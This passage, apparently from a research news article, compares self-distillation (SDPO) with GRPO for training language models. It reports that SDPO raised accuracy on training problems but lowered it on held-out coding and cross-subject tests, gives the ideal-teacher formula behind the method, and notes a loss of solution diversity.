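Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a variant called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages from running its code. SDPO's developers had reported better coding results than GRPO, but they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead held out half of the problems for testing. After 200 training steps, GRPO raised accuracy on these unseen problems by 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.9 for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points respectively, while greatly improving accuracy on the training problems.

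The same thing happened across subjects. Training Qwen3-8B on physics questions with either SDPO or GRPO raised its physics score from 59% to about 73%. Its average score on biology, chemistry, materials science and tool use fell by 12.5 points with SDPO and rose by 0.9 points with GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues trace the theoretical case for self-distillation to an ideal teacher, which would give an attempt $r$ with reward $R(r)$ the probability

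$$p^*(r \mid x) \propto p_\theta(r \mid x)\, e^{R(r)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ favours rewarded attempts more strongly. They prove that moving towards this teacher changes the weights in the same direction as a policy gradient, so it would increase the number of right answers. When they measured the updates from real teachers, those often pointed away from the direction that would have helped on unseen problems. A model with a solution in its prompt is evidently a poor approximation of the ideal teacher.

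Self-distillation can also make a model's solutions less varied. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Developers who sampled 16 solutions per problem from the distilled model for rejection sampling would get slightly more correct solutions, but on fewer problems.
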